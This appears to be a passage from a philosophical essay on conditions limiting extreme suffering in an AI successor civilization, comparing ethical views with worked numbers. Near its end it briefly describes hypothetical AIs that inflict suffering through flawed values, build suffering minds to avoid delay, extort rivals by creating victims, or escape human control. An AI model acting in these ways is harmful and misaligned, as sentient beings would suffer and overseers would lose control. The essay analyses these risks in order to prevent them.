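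Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. If so, people who refuse to trade one for the other are right about human experience, and are mistaken only if they assume the same about artificial minds. Or evolution may have made us overrate suffering even when the pleasure is equally intense, which would be a bias. The experiment with equal intensities offers some evidence of this bias, since the average participant still wanted 62% of people to be happy. But it used only mild feelings, and its most common answer was 51%.

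Bergman grants that the evolutionary explanation has some force, but not much. Evolution also gave people a concern for their relatives and an inclination to cooperate. On reflection, they have kept their concern for relatives but rejected the idea that strangers matter less. He argues that an evolved judgement can be true, and that reflection can help us find out whether it is. This shows that the judgement about torture might survive scrutiny, but we would still need a reason to think it does.

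A stronger reply is that evolution explains the opposing judgements just as well. Animals that never accepted pain for a reward would not hunt or fight for mates, so our willingness to make such trades is evolved too, and so, probably, is our horror at extinction. If an evolutionary origin discredits one of these judgements, it discredits all of them. Evolution also explains why people want 100 happy lives for each unhappy one better than it explains why 45% of Tomasik's respondents said no number of happy years would be enough. Natural selection would favor a strong aversion to agony, but a creature that refused to risk agony for any reward would be at a disadvantage.

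### Judging from comfort and judging from agony

Almost everyone who writes about extreme suffering does so in comfort. Bergman thinks this distorts the debate, because words convey such suffering badly and memory does not preserve what it was like, even for people who have been through it. He therefore gives weight to descriptions from people closer to the experience. A patient with cluster headaches compares the pain to someone pushing a pencil into the eyeball and not stopping. A person with akathisia, an extreme restlessness that some psychiatric drugs cause, compares it to being "continually doused with gasoline and lit on fire". Both conditions have driven people to suicide.

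This testimony is good evidence that some suffering is worse than people in comfort imagine, so it may take more very good lives than they would guess to balance a tortured one. It is weaker evidence that no number of very good lives would be enough. The headache patient had considered jumping from a building if the pain didn't stop, but also had a reason to hold on, which was the prospect of three to five years without attacks once these ended.

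Bergman argues that when people in the middle of an attack say that no happiness would be worth it, whether they are right need not depend on how good pleasure can get. But their claim covers every possible happiness, and people in agony are badly placed to imagine any, just as people in comfort are badly placed to imagine agony. Neither group's judgement is therefore obviously more trustworthy.

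We could test the judgement of a person in agony by asking what else they would agree to. Suppose they would accept ten more hours of the same agony next week to make it stop now. They would then be giving little weight to anything in the future, including suffering, so their refusal of future happiness would not show that suffering has priority. If they turned down that bargain and still refused any amount of future happiness, their judgement would deserve more trust.

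Judgements made calmly by people who have repeatedly known both agony and happiness avoid some of these problems. Many women who remember a very painful labor decide to have another child. But forgetting may make such choices easier. After an accident, an athlete might wish he had never been born, then return to his sport a few months later, once the memory has faded. Surveys of survivors also leave out everyone who found the suffering too much to live with.

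All these people could compare their agony with other parts of their lives, but the 10,000 victims in the example civilization may have nothing to compare theirs with. Anyone judging their lives from outside must extrapolate from people who suffered for less time and had something else to remember or look forward to.

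## Ways to write a suffering condition for AI succession

People who disagree about how bad a tortured life is might still agree on a condition that a successor civilization must meet. Writers on succession have no standard list of such conditions, so the six below are a new classification based on the moral views discussed so far. Their limits, such as 50,000 lives, are illustrative. The table applies the conditions to the example civilization (10,000 tortured lives among 10^16) and to one ten times as large with the same proportion of tortured lives (100,000 among 10^17).

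| Condition | Example civilization | Ten times as large | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tortured lives at all | Fails | Fails | LTNU |
| At most 50,000 tortured lives | Passes | Fails | Views on which the value of happiness has a ceiling or grows ever more slowly |
| At most one tortured life in a trillion | Just passes | Just passes | The total view |
| At most a one-in-a-trillion risk for each member | Just passes | Just passes | Concern for each member's prospects |
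| Fewer tortured lives than the realistic alternative | Passes if the alternative has more than 10,000 | Passes if the alternative has more than 100,000 | LTNU, when some tortured lives are unavoidable |
| No deliberate or preventable torture | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | Objections to using people, and duties of care |

Only the limit on numbers and the comparison with an alternative can give the two civilizations different verdicts.

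### Counting victims or measuring their share

A ban on all extreme suffering is easy to state, but it treats a civilization with one victim and a civilization with a billion as equal failures. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding warns that people who see complete abolition of suffering as the only success may neglect chances to prevent far more suffering in futures where some will remain. LTNU doesn't require this all-or-nothing view, because it prefers fewer tortured lives to more.

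A limit on the number of victims avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the limit. Mogensen's suggested limit of ten billion for the weak form of LTNU would rule out neither civilization. Vinding mentions a possible threshold of 10^20 beings suffering intensely throughout their lives. If one life in a trillion were tortured, a civilization would reach that threshold at 10^32 members.

Vinding uses a population of that size to pose what he calls the "astronomical atrocity problem", which asks whether extremely happy lives for 10^32 people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for 10^24. That is one victim for every 100 million happy people. On Earth today, the same ratio would mean about 80 victims, and many people would call that a triumph. In Vinding's case, there would be ten trillion victims for every human ever born. A limit that sounds strict as a ratio can therefore allow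 more extreme suffering than could physically exist on Earth. Vinding warns against extrapolating from small cases to astronomical ones.

On one view he mentions, each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each tortured life is as bad as the last, so size matters even if the share of tortured lives stays the same. Suppose the value of the happy lives is the square root of their number, and each tortured life subtracts 1,000. The example civilization then scores about +90 million, and one ten times as large scores about +216 million. At a hundred times the original size the score is zero, and any larger civilization is worse than none. Founders with this view would need to limit the number of victims even if the share never rose. The view has the same drawback as Dagher's ceiling, since the value of one person's life depends on how many happy people live elsewhere.

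The total view instead supports a limit on the share of tortured lives. It implies that a civilization of any size is better than nothing as long as that share is below about 1/*d*. If *d* is a million, the limit is about one in a million, and the share in both civilizations is a million times smaller. But the limit depends on how good the other lives are. If they were worth only a thousandth of a very good life, the limit would fall to about one in a billion.

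Founders could meet a limit on the share of victims without helping any of them. A civilization with 10,000 tortured lives among 10^12 members has one victim in 100 million, so it fails the one-in-a-trillion test. If the founders added 10^16 happy minds in distant galaxies, it would pass. On the total view, the new lives are a real gain, but the victims are as badly off as before. Vinding cites evidence that people care much more about helping 100 out of 100 individuals than 100 out of 1,000, although the number helped is the same. This bias could make a falling share look like progress for the victims.

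A limit on the number of victims has the opposite loophole. If the limit were 50,000, ten separate civilizations of 10^16 members would each have 10,000 victims and pass, but a single civilization with the same members would have 100,000 and fail. To close it, the limit would have to cover everything the founders create. It would also have to cover a stated period, because a civilization with 10,000 new victims in every generation would exceed 50,000 in the sixth.

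### What founders can check in advance

Founders have to apply these conditions before any victims exist, so in practice each condition becomes a limit on risk. "At most 50,000 tortured lives" might become "at least a 99% chance of at most 50,000". If each member independently has a one-in-a-trillion risk of a tortured life, the example civilization is almost certain to stay within the limit, and the larger one almost certain to exceed it.

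Both would pass if all their members depended on a single system that almost never failed. Founders who want to rule out that design need a separate limit on how many minds one fault can harm.

A limit on each member's risk suits people who ask what each individual could reasonably accept, and it sets the same standard for both civilizations. A limit on the chance of any victims gets stricter as a civilization grows, so the larger civilization would need a tenth of the smaller one's risk per member.

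### Choosing the alternative

Comparing a successor with the realistic alternative requires deciding what that alternative is. Both civilizations fail if the alternative is an empty universe, but if it is a human future, the result depends on how many tortured lives that future would contain.

A lasting human future may not be possible. Tomasik suspects that most people would want to halt progress toward human-level AI if they realized how much it endangered human survival. But he doubts that anyone could prevent such AI forever by acceptable means, because even a friendly world government that banned it would probably collapse or lose power eventually. If he is right, founders should compare their plan mainly with what other developers would build.

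Comparing a successor with what would happen if it were not built makes the condition easier to pass when that alternative is worse. If refusing to build would lead to a billion tortured lives, a successor with 999 million would pass, even if its founders could easily have prevented most of them. Founders should therefore also compare their plan with the best version they could build.

A suffering condition could compare an AI successor with the present world, but the present world's record is bad. In *Far From Omelas*, an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding (2022) argues that the world is worse than Omelas "on every measure". The misery of the child in Omelas at least supports everyone else's happiness, but Vinding argues that suffering on Earth is widespread and serves no such purpose. He cites the roughly 200 million people who put their lives in the worst category in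 the 2017 World Happiness Report, the tens of billions of chickens and turkeys on factory farms, and the more than a trillion fish that people subject to torturous suffering each year.

Not all of these lives are tortured. A person can give life the lowest possible rating without living in torment. A fish that suffocates on a ship's deck may have had a tolerable life until then, so its suffering might cross a threshold based on intensity but not one based on whole lives. Still, if one in a million of those fish had a tortured life, fishing would produce a million victims a year, 100 times as many as the whole example civilization. Fish probably can feel pain. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a US National Research Council committee that thinks all vertebrates should be considered capable of feeling pain.

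Vinding treats the state of the world as a reason not to spread similar conditions beyond Earth, but a successionist could treat it as a reason to replace Earth's present inhabitants. Which conclusion is right depends on what the successor would do about existing suffering. If AI minds replaced humans, meat farming would probably end because nobody would eat the meat, even if the AIs cared nothing for animals. Wild animals would go on suffering unless the AIs intervened. A successor that spread ecosystems to other planets, or simulated them in enough detail for the animals to be sentient, could multiply the suffering that now occurs in nature.

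### Whether posthuman values would help

In 2018, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a future in which humanity's descendants settle space would probably be good on most views that aim at welfare. They found that extrapolating from today's world does not settle the question. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders by between 100 million and 10 billion to one. The future comes out positive when their model weights each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative when it uses the square root of that number, which narrows the gap between humans and small animals.

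Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future agents will want. Those agents' values could match the values we would hold after careful reflection, be unrelated to them, or be exactly opposed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposed values are the least likely, because there are far more ways to want something different from us than to want the exact opposite. They therefore expect future agents to put more resources into creating bliss than into creating agony. Most of the harm would be a side effect, especially harm to sentient "tools", powerless minds that others create to do a job. These tools could vastly outnumber the powerful agents, but even a little concern for them might help them a lot, because their designers could give them pleasant lives.

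The suffering-focused reply is that agents can share most people's values and still cause a great deal of extreme suffering. Many people already accept some terrible lives in exchange for a flourishing society, and their descendants might do the same on a much larger scale. Values that favor spreading life tend to spread, whether or not they are correct. Misery may also be easier to produce than anything worth having, since intense pain alone would make a world terrible, while mindless pleasure alone might make it only modestly good.

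Even small probabilities could matter a great deal. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth, the expected amount of new wild-animal suffering would equal the amount on Earth.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a future could contain much more bliss than agony and still contain more agony than there has ever been on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space looks bad to someone who cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, at least if the universe would otherwise stay empty. Their argument about values is therefore a reason to expect that only a small share of lives will be tortured, but that share could still be a large number of lives.

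For a limit on numbers, their argument about other settlers matters more. If humanity died out, aliens, a later species on Earth or an AI that humans had lost control of might settle the same region of space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such settlers to share fewer of our values and so to do worse. Whether this justifies going ahead depends on two quantities: the probability *p* that somebody else takes the successor's place if the founders refuse, and the factor *x* by which the replacement would have more tortured lives. Building the successor leads to fewer expected victims only if

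*p* × *x* > 1

Suppose that if we refuse the succession, there is a 10% chance that a rival takes over and creates 500,000 tortured lives, and a 90% chance that nobody creates any. Refusing then leads to 50,000 expected victims. The example civilization passes with 10,000 victims, but the one ten times as large fails with 100,000.

Nobody has good estimates of *p* or *x*, and *p* may depend on who refuses. Vinding notes that persuading relatively compassionate groups not to settle space could leave it to less compassionate ones. He concludes that dogmatically opposing space settlement could be disastrous for people who want to reduce suffering.

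Founders might also propose to build now and let the successor decide later whether to stop expanding. Brauner and Grosse-Holz analyze a similar suggestion and find it adds little value. When their model's 90% range for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to +0.9, the option of stopping added only 0.07. Agents wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway, while the indifferent or malicious agents behind the worst futures would not stop. A promise to review a suffering condition later has the same weakness, because the successors most likely to keep it are also the least likely to cause extreme suffering without it.

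### Deliberate, incidental or preventable

A condition about deliberate or preventable torture does not depend on the number of victims, so founders need to know how such torture might arise in an advanced civilization. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways, which differ in who intends the suffering and what might prevent it.

| Source of suffering | Whether anyone intends it | What might prevent it |
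|---|---|---|
| Torture for punishment or entertainment | Yes | Rules that apply in every part of the civilization |
| Creating victims to extort someone who cares about them | Yes, as a threat | Agreements between powerful agents, and AI designs that resist threats |
| Simulating conscious beings for research | The experiment is intended; the suffering may be a by-product | Limits on what researchers may simulate |
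| Workers whose pain guides their behavior | Usually not for its own sake | Minds that learn without suffering |
| An AI whose values are slightly wrong | Not by the founders | Simple backup goals in case the main ones fail |

Several of these cases are neither clearly deliberate nor clearly accidental. An AI that learned from human history that suffering was noble might inflict it on purpose, even though its founders never wanted it to. A ban on deliberate torture therefore has to specify whose intentions count. Pain that guides workers is a harder case than pain caused by a machine fault, because it helps get the work done. Someone who objects to using the child in Omelas also has reason to object to using these workers.

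"Preventable" is even harder to define, because founders can prevent all the suffering in a civilization by not creating it. The condition needs a limit on how much good they must give up. If *d* is a million, then under the total view founders should give up at most a millionth of the good lives in either civilization to prevent all its torture, while under LTNU they should give up any number. A compromise that required them to give up as much as 1% could mean losing as many as 10^14 good lives in the example civilization, which amounts to valuing the prevention of each tortured life as much as ten billion very good lives.

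The difference could affect how a powerful AI behaves. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. They suggest that a classical utilitarian AI that took this literally might build robots with minds that suffer if designing better ones took longer. If the lost lives would have been very good and *d* is a million, one second's delay would be as bad as 100 million tortured lives. Preventing the example civilization's 10,000 tortured lives would then justify a delay of only a tenth of a millisecond. Such an AI would prefer a world without torture, but it would hardly ever delay settlement to prevent it.

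Writing a suffering condition into an AI's goals also creates a risk of coercion. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI had a backup goal of reducing suffering, rival AIs might create suffering to force it to meet their demands. Founders who wanted a successor to protect its members would need to make sure nobody could exploit that goal.

The safest approach may be to design minds that can't suffer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's point that suffering depends on several conditions, and explains that developers would eliminate the risk of artificial suffering if they could reliably avoid any one of them. Leaving out consciousness would work, but it would also rule out happy lives. Founders would need to find a condition that suffering requires and happiness does not, and nobody yet knows whether one exists.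 They may still have time to look, since digital minds remain largely hypothetical, according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). If someone discovered how to build minds capable of happiness but not of extreme suffering, founders who chose another design could no longer claim that the extreme suffering it led to was unpreventable.
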